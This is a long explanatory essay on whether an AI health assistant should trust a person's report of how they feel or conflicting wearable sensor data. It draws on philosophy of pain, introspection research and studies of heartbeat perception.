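# When a person's report of how they feel conflicts with sensor data: which should an AI assistant trust?

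## How a person's word and a device's data come to disagree

An AI assistant that answers health questions can now draw on two kinds of evidence about the person asking. One is the self-report, which is what a person says about their own experience, body or abilities, such as "I'm exhausted" or "I'm fine to drive". The other is data from devices such as watches, smart rings, glucose monitors and cameras. The two often agree. When they don't, the assistant still has to answer, and its answer will rely on one of them even if nobody decided that it should.

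The problem is fairly new. *Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents* (Lee and Calvo, 2026) describes how early health chatbots ran on scripts and decision trees and relied mainly on what users told them. These chatbots had no data to check a statement like "I slept fine" against. In the past year or two, developers have begun to feed continuous body signals into large language models, the systems behind today's assistants.

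Phones display sensor readings and inferred states in much the same way. A sensor reading is a physical quantity measured by a device, such as heart rate, movement or glucose. An inferred state is a label that software derives from readings, such as "stressed", "recovered" or "in pain". Berg's *What doctors want patients to know about health wearables* quotes the internist Aliasgar Chittalia, who calls heart rate one of the "more direct measures" and describes stress scores, calories burned and sleep quality as "estimates created by algorithms". The message "you were stressed at three o'clock" is therefore a guess about what a measurement, such as a heart rate of 95, meant.

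### From the body to the person's words

A person whose blood sugar is falling may feel shaky, sweaty or hungry. They interpret the sensation, then put that interpretation into words. Researchers use the term interoception for sensing and interpreting signals from inside the body, and either step can fail.

A person may not feel what the device detects. Some people who have had diabetes for years stop feeling the warning signs of low blood sugar, so they are sincere when they say they feel fine. A person can also feel shaky but blame coffee or nerves before a meeting. Others understand what is happening but say something else, because "I'm fine" is what people usually say, because a colleague can see the screen, or because they have to give the app a number from 0 to 10 and don't know what a 6 means. The assistant can't tell from the words "I'm fine" which of these has happened.

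A report of pain can go wrong in fewer ways, because it describes the sensation itself rather than a bodily fact that the sensation might misrepresent. People can easily be wrong about what is causing a pain, but it is much harder to see how they could be wrong about being in pain. They can still exaggerate it, play it down or choose an unsuitable number when rating it.

### From the body to the assistant's sentence

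Device data goes through more steps than a person's report does. A bodily state produces a signal, software computes features from the signal, more software turns those features into a label, and a language model turns the label into a sentence.

Suppose a woman has just run for a bus and her heart is beating fast. Her watch measures her heartbeat by shining light into her skin and detecting how her blood changes it. This signal can already be poor. Chittalia notes in Berg's article that a device can misread movement or skin contact and raise an alert when there is no medical problem. Google lists physiology, the device's position and the wearer's activity as factors affecting heart-rate accuracy. Some studies suggest that the optical method works less well on darker skin, according to Nautilus' *The Pitfalls of AI Health Coaches*, so people with darker skin may get more errors.

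The software computes features from the signal. Some are simple, such as heart rate. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, is more easily distorted by movement, so WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, measures it during sleep, when people move less. Other features depend on estimates. WHOOP's "Sleep Performance" compares the sleep a person got with the sleep they need, and WHOOP uses machine learning to estimate from raw signals when they fell asleep and woke up. Suppose a user needs eight hours, sleeps for six and a half and lies awake but still for another hour. The correct figure is 81 per cent, but if the algorithm counts the still hour as sleep, it reports 94 per cent.

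The label a device puts on its data can also cause disagreement. WHOOP combines heart rate variability, resting heart rate, Sleep Performance and breathing rate into a daily Recovery percentage, and colours it green from 67 upwards, yellow from 34 to 66 and red below that. A user whose score rises from 66 to 67 has hardly changed, but the description changes from ready for "moderate amounts" of strain to "primed to perform". The word "recovery" also covers much more than these four measurements. A stress label has a different weakness. Lee and Calvo point out that a raised heart rate could come from exercise, caffeine or a stressful meeting, and the signal alone isn't enough to tell which.

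Last, a language model selects what to write about and writes the sentence. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) explains how Google's system handles the question "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" One component manages the conversation and another fetches and analyses the data. Together they check that recent data exist, pick the metrics, contrast the relevant days and compare the results with the user's baseline and with population figures. A poor choice at any of these steps produces a fluent answer about the wrong nights. Oura, which makes a smart ring, warns users that its assistant's figures may sometimes differ from those elsewhere in the same app.

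Lee and Calvo think most of the ethical trouble arises at this last link. People take typed text to be subjective and sensor data to be objective, so when a model turns a shaky inference into "you are stressed", they trust the statement more than the inference warrants. Lee and Calvo call this the "illusion of objectivity". Their short workshop paper argues for a design approach and reports no experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the mechanism is plausible. The woman at the bus stop, for example, reads that she is stressed but sees no mention of the bus.

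### Disagreement without a mistake

A person's report and a device's data can differ even when both are accurate. WHOOP states that its Recovery score reflects the cardiovascular and nervous systems and not muscle soreness, so a lifter with a rested heart and very sore legs can get a high score and feel terrible. The two conflict only if someone takes "recovered" to mean "not tired".

The companies have tended to favour the number when it disagrees with how a person feels. WHOOP says in a summary of one of its podcasts that a surprising Recovery score often captures physiological stress that soreness or mood can miss. Google (2026) launched its health coach worldwide with a quotation from the basketball player Stephen Curry, who says he can "subjectively" report feeling great but that "there's an objective number" to show whether to push or pull back. The number may well be the better guide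 on some mornings, for instance when resting heart rate climbs before a person feels ill. But soreness and mood can also reflect things that a heart-based score misses, and a number computed from estimated sleep isn't objective in the sense that a thermometer reading is.

### The assistants that now receive both

As of early December 2026, at least five widely available products each give a single model both a user's words and their body data.

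ChatGPT is the largest AI assistant, and more than 300 million people a week ask it health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Since 23 July, US users have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of health data. OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, also lists Health Connect, the Android equivalent. Data from a ring or wristband reach ChatGPT through those two stores, and some proprietary scores may not be transferred. A WHOOP user could therefore be discussing a Recovery score with an assistant that has some of the heart data behind it but not the score itself. Users can correct outdated records, such as a medication they have stopped taking, but it is less clear what they would correct when how they feel contradicts last night's heart rate.

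According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude has been able to read health and fitness data on phones since 12 January 2026 for US subscribers on two paid plans. It can also connect to lab results and health records. Anthropic says it is designed to acknowledge uncertainty and to direct people to professionals for personal guidance.

The other three come from companies that sell the sensors. Google renamed the Fitbit app Google Health and released its coach globally in May 2026. The coach draws on sleep, fitness and nutrition data, location, weather and, where the user shares them, medical records. Users can also change a workout by telling the coach something like "I've injured my foot", an example Google gives on a help page where it also tells people in pain not to rely on the coach to judge whether an exercise is safe. Oura Advisor uses the ring's scores, the user's tags and past conversations.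 Before it offers one of the week-long plans that Oura began rolling out in November, it asks up to three questions about things the ring cannot detect, such as caffeine habits or a work schedule. When the plan ends, it asks how the week felt and, if there are enough data, shows how the metrics moved. Oura tells users that seven days is often too short for the metrics to change, so the company already expects that some people will feel better without their metrics changing. WHOOP combines continuous measurements with what members share about their goals and routines. Baker (2026), in *Inside Look*, lists a memory of life events that members can edit and a journal they can fill in by voice or text.

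Doctors have been slower to adopt wearable data. Berg cites a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association and Medscape of more than 2,200 physicians in six countries. No more than 6 per cent in any country said wearable data had become a full part of their clinical routine. Their worries included accuracy and false alarms.

### Five conflicts

Five cases cover most of the ways in which the two sources can collide.

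1. A user rates their pain at 8 out of 10. Their watch shows a normal heart rate, and software that analyses the camera image labels their face calm.
2. A user says they are exhausted. Their recovery score that morning is 92, deep in WHOOP's green band and far above its members' average of about 58.
3. A user says "I'm calm". The app shows a high stress score.
4. A user says "I'm fine to drive". Their wearable has logged five hours of sleep a night for the past five nights.
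5. A user says "I feel fine". Their continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor worn on the body, reads 52 mg/dL (2.9 mmol/L). In diabetes care anything under 70 mg/dL counts as low, and a level under 54 calls for immediate action.

The device evidence varies considerably from case to case. The glucose figure is a sensor reading of the thing that matters. The sleep log is an estimate of something fairly concrete. The recovery score, the stress score and the calm face are inferred states. The normal heart rate in the first case is accurate, but it doesn't measure pain.

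### Deferring and pushing back

An assistant can either defer to the user or push back. If it defers, it accepts the user's statement as settling the question and builds its answer on it. In the second case, it would plan an easy day for the exhausted person and not let the 92 affect the plan. If it pushes back, it tells the user that other evidence conflicts with what they said and why that matters, then leaves the decision to them. In the fifth case, it would point out that the monitor shows 52, that a level this low is dangerous even without symptoms, and that the user should check it with a finger-prick test and keep fast-acting sugar within reach. Pushing back doesn't mean overruling the user, either by announcing that they feel unwell or by quietly writing the answer as if they had said so.

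The simple rule "always believe the user" fails badly in the glucose case, though it is respectful and protects people from being told by a gadget what they feel. The user may be entirely right about how they feel while their sugar is low enough to make them pass out, and low sugar also impairs the judgement they would need in order to notice. In the driving case, someone who needs eight hours of sleep but gets five for five nights is fifteen hours short, and their tiredness also impairs their judgement of how tired they are.

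An assistant should not always believe the data over the person. A steady pulse and a calm face don't measure pain, and many people with chronic pain look normal while they hurt. An assistant that responded to a pain rating of 8 out of 10 with reassurance about heart rate would have no measurement of pain to support it, and could talk someone out of seeking care. If it always believed the data, it would also tell the exhausted user to train hard because of a score that doesn't include muscle soreness.

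A third rule, to believe whichever source is more worrying, works better than either. An assistant following it takes the pain and the exhaustion seriously, keeps the tired driver off the road and catches the low glucose. The rule works less well when a calm user has a high stress score, perhaps after two coffees, and the app tells them they are stressed. Lee and Calvo warn that such an alert can cause anxiety, which worsens the physiological signals, which then seem to confirm the alert. Jonathan Martin, a psychiatrist interviewed in Berg's article, describes the same loop in people with atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. The watch flags an irregular rhythm, the wearer worries, their heart rate rises, and the worry may set off or prolong the irregularity. Martin doesn't often see wearables cause anxiety, and when he does, it is mostly in patients already prone to anxiety, obsessional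 thoughts or perfectionism. An assistant that always passes on the more alarming source would suit these patients poorly.

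## Decide what the user's statement is about

A short sentence often contains two or three claims that need different evidence, so an assistant has to work out what the user is talking about before it asks which source is right. Rules such as always believing the user, the data or the more worrying source miss this step because they accept or reject the statement as a whole.

### Four kinds of claim

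An experience claim is about what something feels like to the speaker, such as "it hurts". A body claim is about a physical condition, such as "my blood sugar is normal". A cause claim is about why the speaker feels something, such as "the new tablets are making me tired". An ability claim is about what the speaker can safely do, such as "I'm fine to drive".

One way to sort statements is by what would show that the speaker was wrong. A finger-prick test could show that someone is wrong about their blood sugar, and a driving simulator could show that they are wrong about their driving. Checking whether tablets are causing tiredness would take longer. The speaker might change the medicine, with a doctor's agreement, and see whether the tiredness goes away. There is no obvious test that would show someone is wrong when they say "it hurts". This is a large part of why people give a person's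 word about their own mental states a special standing, which philosophers call first-person authority.

The sentence "I'm exhausted because I slept badly" contains at least three claims. The exhaustion is an experience, and "because" introduces a cause. "I slept badly" can mean that the user slept for only a few hours, which is a claim about the body, or that they woke unrefreshed, which is another report of experience. Suppose the user's ring logged nearly eight hours of sleep. That is evidence against a short night, though a ring can mistake lying still for sleep, but it doesn't show whether the user feels exhausted. If the user really did sleep for eight hours, a short night doesn't explain the exhaustion, and the assistant has more reason to ask about it, because an infection or a new medicine might be the cause. An assistant that treated the sentence as a single claim could easily reply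 that the user slept well and should be feeling good.

The same statement can make different claims in different contexts. Taken literally, "I feel fine" is a claim about experience, and a user who says it while their glucose monitor reads 52 is probably telling the truth. But if the assistant has just mentioned the 52, the user most likely means "my sugar can't really be that low". That is a claim about the body, and feeling fine is weak evidence for it. If the assistant can't tell which claim the user is making, it can ask.

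Few people think that first-person authority extends to causes and abilities. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) notes that philosophers and psychologists often doubt how well people know their own skills, motives and reasons for deciding, including why they picked one pair of socks over another. He also describes a demonstration from Daniel Dennett, in which a person looks straight ahead, holds a playing card at arm's length out of view to one side, and slowly moves it inwards. Most people are astonished at how close to the centre the card must be before they can tell a jack from a queen. They had been wrong about their own eyesight for years without noticing. "I'm fine to drive" is also a claim about ability, and could be wrong in the same way.

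### The argument for believing someone who says it hurts

Nurses have long had a simple rule for claims about experience. In 1968 Margo McCaffery, a pioneer of pain management in nursing, defined pain as "whatever the experiencing person says it is", occurring when and where the person says it does. She was reacting to the persistent undertreatment of pain. ONS Voice, a publication of the Oncology Nursing Society, describes her words as a touchstone for clinicians.

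The argument behind the rule goes roughly like this:

1. Pain is an experience.
2. An experience is present if the person feels it.
3. The person has access to their own experience that no instrument has.
4. So when a person says that they are in pain, others should accept it.

The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) agrees that pain is an experience. Its definition, revised in 2020 and discussed by Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020) in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, describes pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or that resembles one that does. The last clause matters for people with chronic pain because it allows for pain where a doctor can find no damage. In the accompanying notes, the IASP distinguishes pain from nociception, the nervous system's response to a harmful stimulus, and warns that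 nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. Similarly, the damage visible on scans of arthritic knees often doesn't match how much the knees hurt.

The IASP is more guarded than McCaffery was about whether to believe the person. Its task force's 2019 consultation draft said that a person's report of pain "should be accepted as such and respected", but the final note says only that it "should be respected". Raja and colleagues give no reason for the cut, though some of the 808 responses to the consultation raised the possibility that people misrepresent pain for "secondary gain", meaning benefits such as money or time off work. A doctor can respect a report while privately doubting part of it. An assistant that defers to the report also accepts it, so the IASP's note alone doesn't justify deferring.

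The task force also consulted Peter Singer, who brought in two other philosophers, Adam Shriver and Nicholas Shea. In their letter, they complained that the IASP's older definition, from 1979, confused what it is to be in pain with how to tell whether someone is. McCaffery's rule has the same fault in a stronger form. Taken literally as a definition, it implies that anyone who claims to have a headache has one, and that a baby, who can't make the claim, never does. The rule is far more defensible as advice to a nurse, but it then depends on the speaker being sincere and finding words that fit the feeling, two conditions that the argument above leaves out.

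### Whether a pain has to be felt

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid wrote in 1785 that pain, "when it is not felt, has no existence". Most philosophers since have agreed, and many have said that common sense supports them. Christopher Hill, for example, described an injured soldier who has a severe pain that never reaches his consciousness, and reported that everyone he asked found the idea absurd.

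In *Unfelt pain*, Reuter and Sytsma (2018) surveyed more than 1,600 native English speakers across 17 small studies and found something quite different. In one study, 57 people read about soldiers who are badly wounded, deny feeling anything and only hurt after the battle. Seventy per cent said that such a soldier has a pain during the fighting but doesn't feel it. In another, a factory worker called Sally burns her hand, takes a painkiller and says that it doesn't hurt when the doctor presses on it. Two thirds of 67 people said that there was still a pain in her hand. Even when a soldier died before he felt anything, 67 per cent of 97 people said that he had a pain.

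Some of the wording may have nudged people towards these answers. When Reuter and Sytsma simply asked how many pains are felt, "all" was the most common reply, at 46 per cent. They suspect that people took the question to be about whether pains are felt at some point. When they instead asked how much of the time a person feels a pain that they have, under 9 per cent said all of the time.

Salomons, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Is Pain “All in your Mind”?*, showed that the public can also think of pain as a feeling, as the philosophers do. They wrote eight new scenarios in which injury and feeling do not match. In one, a skater visibly damages her wrist and insists that it never hurt. In another, a man writhes with stomach pain for which doctors can find no cause. The 82 participants answered on a seven-point scale, and their average answer favoured the view of pain as a feeling in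 all eight scenarios. Participants tended to deny that the skater had pain and to accept that the man did. When the researchers mixed in scenarios that stressed bodily damage, the answers moved towards the middle but stayed on the same side. Borg, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power*, conclude that the ordinary idea of pain has more than one strand, so people sometimes mean the feeling and sometimes the damage.

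An assistant has to work out whether a statement is about how the user feels or about the condition of their body. A user who has taken ibuprofen for a sprained ankle and says "the pain's gone, so I'll run tomorrow" is the authority on whether the ankle hurts, but their statement gives the assistant very little information about the ligament.

Unfelt pain is still no reason to doubt people who say they hurt, but feeling a pain one doesn't have would be. Reuter and Sytsma mention an earlier study in which almost two thirds of participants accepted that people can hallucinate a pain. Salomons and colleagues describe this kind of case, in which someone seems to have a pain in the ankle but the cause is an unexpected side effect of a new medicine. That person still hurts. They are wrong about the state of the ankle, which is a mistaken body claim. Reuter and Sytsma also observe that people usually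 treat others as authoritative about whether they have a pain.

### How someone could be wrong about their own experience

It is close to a truism that if someone feels an experience, they are having it. But people report what they believe they are experiencing, and it doesn't follow that the belief is true. Philosophers in the tradition of Descartes held that nobody can be mistaken about their own current experience. According to Schwitzgebel, that view is now largely out of favour, but he thinks its critics have been far too mild. In his opinion, most people are bad at describing even the basic features of their current experience, even when they are calm and paying attention.

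Schwitzgebel's best example is vision. When asked how much of a desk they see clearly at one moment, most people say a fairly wide patch. After he has them attend to the parts of the scene they aren't looking straight at, most decide that the clear area is tiny and moves with their eyes. They were wrong either before the exercise or after it. He also describes a 2002 summer seminar where professional philosophers of mind spent a week on whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond mental images and emotions. At the end, 17 said it does and 8 said it doesn't. Unless people's minds differ enormously, one group was badly mistaken about something that had been going on in their own heads all week. Schwitzgebel suspects that people stay confident about such things because nobody ever exposes their mistakes.

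His case is weakest for pain, and he grants that it is hard to go far wrong about a really vivid one. He has doubts about less clear cases, such as mild pains that people confuse with itches or tingles, the footballer who sincerely denies that he is hurt, and the difficulty of saying exactly where a pain is. He also wonders whether some psychosomatic pain might be a sincere belief in a pain that isn't there.

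One reply is that his strongest examples concern the structure of experience, such as how wide the clear part of vision is, whereas an assistant usually needs to know something like whether the user's back hurts. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, offer another reply. They argue that the case against introspection risks confusing, roughly, judging that one's experience is of a certain kind with simply being aware of the experience. This distinction may well defend awareness against that case, but it helps an assistant less, because the assistant receives only the user's typed judgement.

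A person doesn't have to be infallible to be the best available witness to how they feel. If someone says their back is agony, a normal heart rate is weak evidence that they're wrong. Raja and colleagues cite an IASP task force which concluded that even brain scans, a much more sophisticated tool than a watch, can't replace what people say about their pain. Developing a pain detector also requires people's reports, because its makers have no other way to find out which signals go with pain.

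This last point proves less than it seems to. People trusted the first thermometers only after the readings roughly matched their own sense of hot and cold, and now they trust a thermometer over that sense. They might conceivably come to trust a pain detector in the same way. But temperature is a property of the bathwater, whereas pain is the feeling itself, so if a detector contradicted a clear-headed person in severe pain, there would be no further evidence to support its reading.

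Djordjevic and Saab (2024), in *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters*, object to McCaffery's rule for another reason. They think it makes pain private, as though only the sufferer could know what "pain" refers to and a groan or a limp were connected with it only by accident. Following Wittgenstein, they answer that people learn and use the word together, in public, and can usually convey their pain. If that is right, other people can get real evidence about someone's pain, including from instruments. Djordjevic and Saab still want self-reports to remain the ground truth, with physiological signals added, which is close to what nurses are supposed to do under the rule.

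An assistant should still, by default, trust a person's report of a strong, present sensation over any consumer device's data, because the report is better evidence. That advantage shrinks as the sensation gets fainter or the question calls for a finer distinction, such as whether the feeling is an ache or a tingle.

### Mistakes, bad wording and strategy

A person can know what they feel and still report it falsely by choosing a misleading word, such as "pain" for a tight chest or "discomfort" for a pain. Asking them to describe the feeling usually helps with that. It helps much less when they are mistaken about the feeling itself, though closer attention can correct some of those mistakes, as it did for Schwitzgebel's desk-gazers.

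People may also misreport how they feel on purpose. In *Pain Testimonies, Testimonial Injustice, and the Burden of Trust*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association), the philosopher Jada Wiggleton-Little describes patients who play down their pain because they expect a doctor to dismiss a dramatic account. She discusses a television advertisement for an endometriosis drug in which a woman tells her clinician she has "just some cramps", while her double voices what she is thinking, that the pain feels like stabbing knives and sometimes keeps her off work. *Objective Pain Assessment*, a review of the limits of pain scales, reports that some patients understate their pain because they are ashamed or scared to show weakness. Others have reasons to exaggerate, and Wiggleton-Little accepts that doctors are not unreasonable to worry about prescribing opioids to someone who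 wants a high.

The woman with the cramps knows exactly how bad her pain is. Doubting her sincerity is a reason to consider who will see her answer and what depends on it, not to treat a watch as a more accurate measure of her pain. People have little reason to exaggerate to an assistant that controls no drugs or money. They are more likely to understate a problem, for example by typing "I'm fine" where a colleague can read it.

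### What an 8 out of 10 measures

Assistants and doctors make mistakes because a pain score looks like a measurement. The scale usually runs from 0, "no pain", to 10, often described as "the worst pain imaginable". Rosàs Tosas (2021) explains in *The downgrading of pain sufferers’ credibility* that the number depends on what the person imagines that worst pain to be and how well they can compare their own pain with it. Two people with the same pain can therefore give different scores. Someone who has passed a kidney stone may mean something very different by 10 than someone who hasn't, and their own scale may have changed that day.

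There is no independent measure of how much pain a person feels, so nobody can show that a reported 8 is really a 5. This makes it hard to evaluate the claim in *Objective Pain Assessment* that many people with chronic pain tend to magnify its severity. A high score can also reflect more than intensity. A post on the IASP website suggests that people who report 8 or 9 for months may be trying to convey their suffering as a whole, because the form has no other place for it.

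A user who rates their pain at 8 is telling the assistant that it hurts a great deal, and the assistant should defer to that. It should not compare the 8 with a heart rate or with another user's 6. The rating is more useful when compared with the same user's earlier ratings. A rise from 4 on Monday to 8 on Wednesday probably means that something has changed, and what the pain now stops the user from doing will often be more informative than either rating.

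### Why emotions are harder

Schwitzgebel describes his wife remarking that he seems angry about being stuck with the dishes again. He reflects, sincerely tries to find the anger, and says he isn't angry. By his own account he is wrong, as he usually is on these occasions, because she reads his face better than he introspects.

"I'm not angry" can mean at least three things. It may be about a feeling, like a report of pain. It may be about a disposition, such as a readiness to snap at people. Or it may be about visible behaviour, such as clenching his jaw or putting plates down hard. The speaker is no better placed than others to observe his jaw, and someone who has lived with him for years may be a better judge of whether he is about to snap. He has special authority only about the feeling, and Schwitzgebel doubts even that. A defender of introspection could say of Schwitzgebel's own denial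 of anger that the anger was there but unfelt, or that he felt it and gave it the wrong name. Schwitzgebel thinks he may simply have missed a feeling he was having. He concedes that his picture of himself got in the way, but adds that something like this nearly always does with emotions.

People's reports of emotion are less reliable than their reports of pain, because an emotion includes thoughts, tendencies and behaviour as well as feelings, and people often care how it makes them look. Reports of depression are even less reliable. Diagnosis starts with the patient's account, but Djordjevic and Saab point out that the criteria for major depression include signs such as weight loss and disturbed sleep, and that a trained psychiatrist can correct a patient's honest self-diagnosis.

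A user who says "I'm calm" while the app shows a high stress score could therefore mean several things. If they mean that they feel calm, the assistant should start by believing them, though with less confidence than if they reported severe pain. If they mean that their body is at rest, the heart rate behind the score is relevant evidence and may show that they are wrong. If they mean that they are coping well with a bad month, neither the feeling nor the score is strong evidence, and a partner's view or a record of the past few weeks could be better. Schwitzgebel's wife also had better grounds for judging his mood than a stress score provides, because she knew his face and knew about the dishes.

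### People who cannot report

Infants, people with advanced dementia and some people with severe brain injuries can't say what they feel. Taken literally, McCaffery's rule would mean they have no pain, which nobody believes. The IASP's 1979 definition had a milder version of this problem because it referred to experiences "described in terms of" tissue damage. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* reports that critics faulted it for excluding people who can't describe anything. The 2020 task force first tried "perceived as such damage", then learned from the philosopher Murat Aydede, among others, that this might exclude the same people. According to the final notes, speech is only one of several ways to express pain, and being unable to communicate doesn't rule pain out.

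When a person can't report pain, others have to rely on observation. Singer, Shriver and Shea wanted a list of verbal, physiological, behavioural or neural signs of pain to accompany the definition. Cohen, Quintner and van Rysewyk (2018), in *Reconsidering the International Association for the Study of Pain definition of pain*, went further and proposed defining pain as a "mutually recognizable" experience, which makes other people's recognition part of the definition. The task force, which included Cohen, preferred to define pain from the sufferer's perspective wherever possible. That seems better, because a baby whose pain nobody recognises is still in pain. Judging another person's pain is hard in practice. MacLeod and Camargo‐Plazas (2021), writing about nurses in long-term care, argue that objective assessment alone is not enough for residents with dementia, and that subjectivity is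 an essential part of judging their pain.

An assistant will mostly hear about these people from somebody else. A daughter might write, "Mum can't talk any more, but I don't think she's in pain." She is reporting her mother's experience, and first-person authority doesn't pass to a relative. She is judging from what she has observed, such as her mother's face when someone turns her in bed, whether she guards one hip, and how she behaved before. That evidence may be excellent, but other observations can correct it, and an assistant should pay more attention to a change in movement or heart rate than it would if the mother could speak for herself. Many people in the earlier stages of dementia can still answer a simple question about whether something hurts, and their answer should come first.

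### Who has the better evidence by default

The defaults below are starting points for when the assistant doesn't yet know how good a particular sensor is or how well a particular user reads their own body.

| Kind of claim | Example | Better evidence by default | What could overturn the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (a sensation) | "It hurts" | The speaker | A reason to understate or exaggerate; a sensation too faint to identify; confusion or intoxication |
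| Experience (an emotion) | "I'm calm" | The speaker, by a smaller margin | The view of someone who knows them well; behaviour over days or weeks that doesn't fit |
| Body | "My blood sugar is normal" | A device or test that measures that condition directly | A loose or faulty sensor; a more accurate test; a label that only estimates the condition |
| Cause | "The new tablets are making me tired" | Neither alone: the speaker knows the circumstances, and records can show the timing | The tiredness began before the tablets, or continues after a doctor changes them; a test finds another cause |
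| Ability | "I'm fine to drive" | Recent performance and known risks, such as five short nights | A proper test of the ability; the speaker's own doubts, since "I don't feel safe to drive" deserves belief even when the data look good |

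## Check how well people can sense what they are reporting

Many bodily states produce no feeling at all, so how much an assistant relies on "I feel fine" should depend on whether a person in that state would normally notice anything. Studies of particular conditions, such as low blood sugar and short sleep, are more useful for judging this than research on interoception, the sensing of signals from inside the body. Most interoception research concerns the heartbeat, and much of the heartbeat work relies on a test that many researchers no longer trust.

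### Accuracy, self-rated sensitivity and insight

Someone who says "I'm in tune with my body" could mean several things. *Knowing your own heart* (Garfinkel, Seth and colleagues, 2015) separates three of them. Interoceptive accuracy is how closely a person's perception of a bodily signal matches a measurement of it. Self-rated sensitivity, usually called "sensibility" by researchers, is how good the person believes they are at noticing such signals. Interoceptive insight, called "awareness" in older papers including this one, is how well the person's confidence matches their accuracy.

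Insight, the least familiar of these, is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. In *Interoceptive profiles of eating and weight disorders*, Lutz, Arend and colleagues (2025) convert accuracy and confidence to scales from 0 to 100, then subtract the gap between them from 100. Someone with an accuracy of 50 and a confidence of 100 gets 50 for insight. Someone who scores 20 on both gets 100, because they are bad at the task and know it. An assistant could work quite well with that person, because they would say "I can't really tell" when they couldn't.

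Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Garfinkel and colleagues tested 80 people and found that accuracy, self-rated sensitivity and insight were distinct, and corresponded significantly only among the most accurate people. Snell, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the role of interoception in anxious traits and symptoms*, tested 103 people, mostly young women, on two heartbeat tasks. The correlation between accuracy and confidence was 0.27 on one task, so confidence accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in accuracy. On the other task it was −0.07, which is close to zero. Questionnaire answers about bodily awareness didn't significantly predict performance either. So an assistant learns very little about a user's accuracy when the user says they know their own body.

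Snell and colleagues use a newer framework, by Suksasilp and Garfinkel, which adds how much attention people pay to their bodies and how they interpret sensations. *Making sense of sensation* divides interpretation into working out what caused a sensation and deciding what it means for oneself. A woman who correctly notices that her heart is racing would do well on a test of accuracy, even if she wrongly blames coffee and concludes that she can ignore it.

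### Counting heartbeats

The most common test of accuracy is the heartbeat counting task. A participant sits still and silently counts their heartbeats, without feeling for a pulse, over several periods of perhaps 25, 35 and 45 seconds, while a monitor records the true number. For each period the researcher calculates

accuracy = 1 − |actual − counted| / actual

and then averages the results. If the heart beats 70 times and the participant counts 35, the score is 1 − 35/70, or 0.5. But a participant who feels nothing, and happens to know that a resting heart beats about 70 times a minute, can answer 70 for a one-minute period and score a perfect 1.0.

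Many participants in heartbeat counting tasks estimate at least some of their heartbeats instead of feeling them. In *The Heartbeat Counting Task Largely Involves non-Interoceptive Processes*, Desmedt, Luminet and Corneille gave 123 students the usual task and then asked them to repeat it, reporting only the beats they felt. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.30. Nearly 92 per cent of the students said they had estimated their heart rate at least some of the time in the first round. Desmedt and colleagues acknowledge that the new instructions may also have made people reluctant to count faint beats, so the drop doesn't prove that half of the original score was guesswork. In a follow-up, *Contribution of time estimation and knowledge to heartbeat counting task performance* (2020), Desmedt and others again found that people given the original instructions relied on their sense of time and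 their general knowledge.

Zamariola, Maurage and colleagues (2018), in *Interoceptive accuracy scores from the heartbeat counting task are problematic*, combined data from 572 students. More than 95 per cent counted too few beats. On average, their hearts beat about 77 times a minute and they reported roughly 50. Because people undercount, their score depends on their heart rate. A person who counts 50 beats in a minute scores 0.83 if their heart beats 60 times and 0.63 if it beats 80 times, even if they sensed their heartbeat no better in the first case. Across the whole group, the correlation between actual and counted beats was only 0.16.

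Zamariola and colleagues also argue that the score can't rank the better performers, because actual and counted beats correlated most strongly in the middle fifth of scorers. This argument is weaker, because sorting people by score groups together those who miss a similar share of their beats, which alone produces high correlations within a group.

Zamariola and colleagues describe the best evidence against the task, an older experiment on patients with pacemakers. The experimenters set the patients' hearts to 50, 75 or 110 beats a minute, and the number of beats the patients reported didn't change. If the patients had been feeling their heartbeats, their counts should have risen when the rate more than doubled.

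The task still has defenders. Ainley, Tsakiris and Pollatos (2020), in a comment on the 572-student paper, call its data, reasoning and analysis misconceived. Others point out that people's scores are fairly stable over time and that some studies link them to brain activity. Murphy (2023), in *Interoception*, answers that people's beliefs about their heart rate are stable too, and that the brain activity may reflect attention to the heart rather than accurate perception of it. She regrets relying solely on the task in much of her early work and plans to leave her remaining data from it unpublished.

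The main alternative is the heartbeat detection (or discrimination) task, in which participants judge whether a series of tones or flashes is in time with their heart. General knowledge doesn't help, and about 70 per cent of people fail the "gold standard" versions, according to Murphy. But people feel the beat at slightly different delays, so someone who feels it clearly can still give the wrong answer. *The relationship between heartbeat counting and heartbeat discrimination* (Hickman, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2020) combined 22 studies that used both tasks and found only a small relationship between the accuracy scores, which Murphy, who worked on that analysis, puts at 0.21. Confidence on the two tasks was rather more closely related than accuracy was, and insight wasn't related at all. Newer tests share these problems. *Operationalizing the Mind–Body Connection* cites a review of 13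 measures introduced since 2015, all of which were versions of the same two ideas.

Most people sitting quietly probably can't feel individual heartbeats. If a user at a desk says their heart rate is normal, this is weak evidence, and a decent recording of their pulse is better. People are more likely to feel a stronger signal. In *Factors Linking Interoception and Sleep Across the Adult Lifespan*, Seo, Nishiyama and colleagues (2025) had volunteers tap along with their heartbeat while holding their breath, because holding the breath makes the beats easier to detect. Murphy suggests that someone who can't feel their heart after hard exercise is much more likely to have a real difficulty sensing it than someone who can't feel it at rest.

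### Why a poor heartbeat score doesn't discredit a report of pain

The evidence suggests that people don't have one general ability to read their bodies. An assistant therefore can't test a user once, perhaps by comparing their guesses about their heart rate with their watch, and use the result to decide whether to trust everything else they report. In *There is no such thing as interoception*, Schoeller and colleagues review studies that gave the same people tests of different bodily senses. People who did well at sensing their heartbeat did no better at detecting resistance to their breathing. In a larger set of tests covering the heart, breathing, gut and pain, most correlations between results were weak and not statistically significant.

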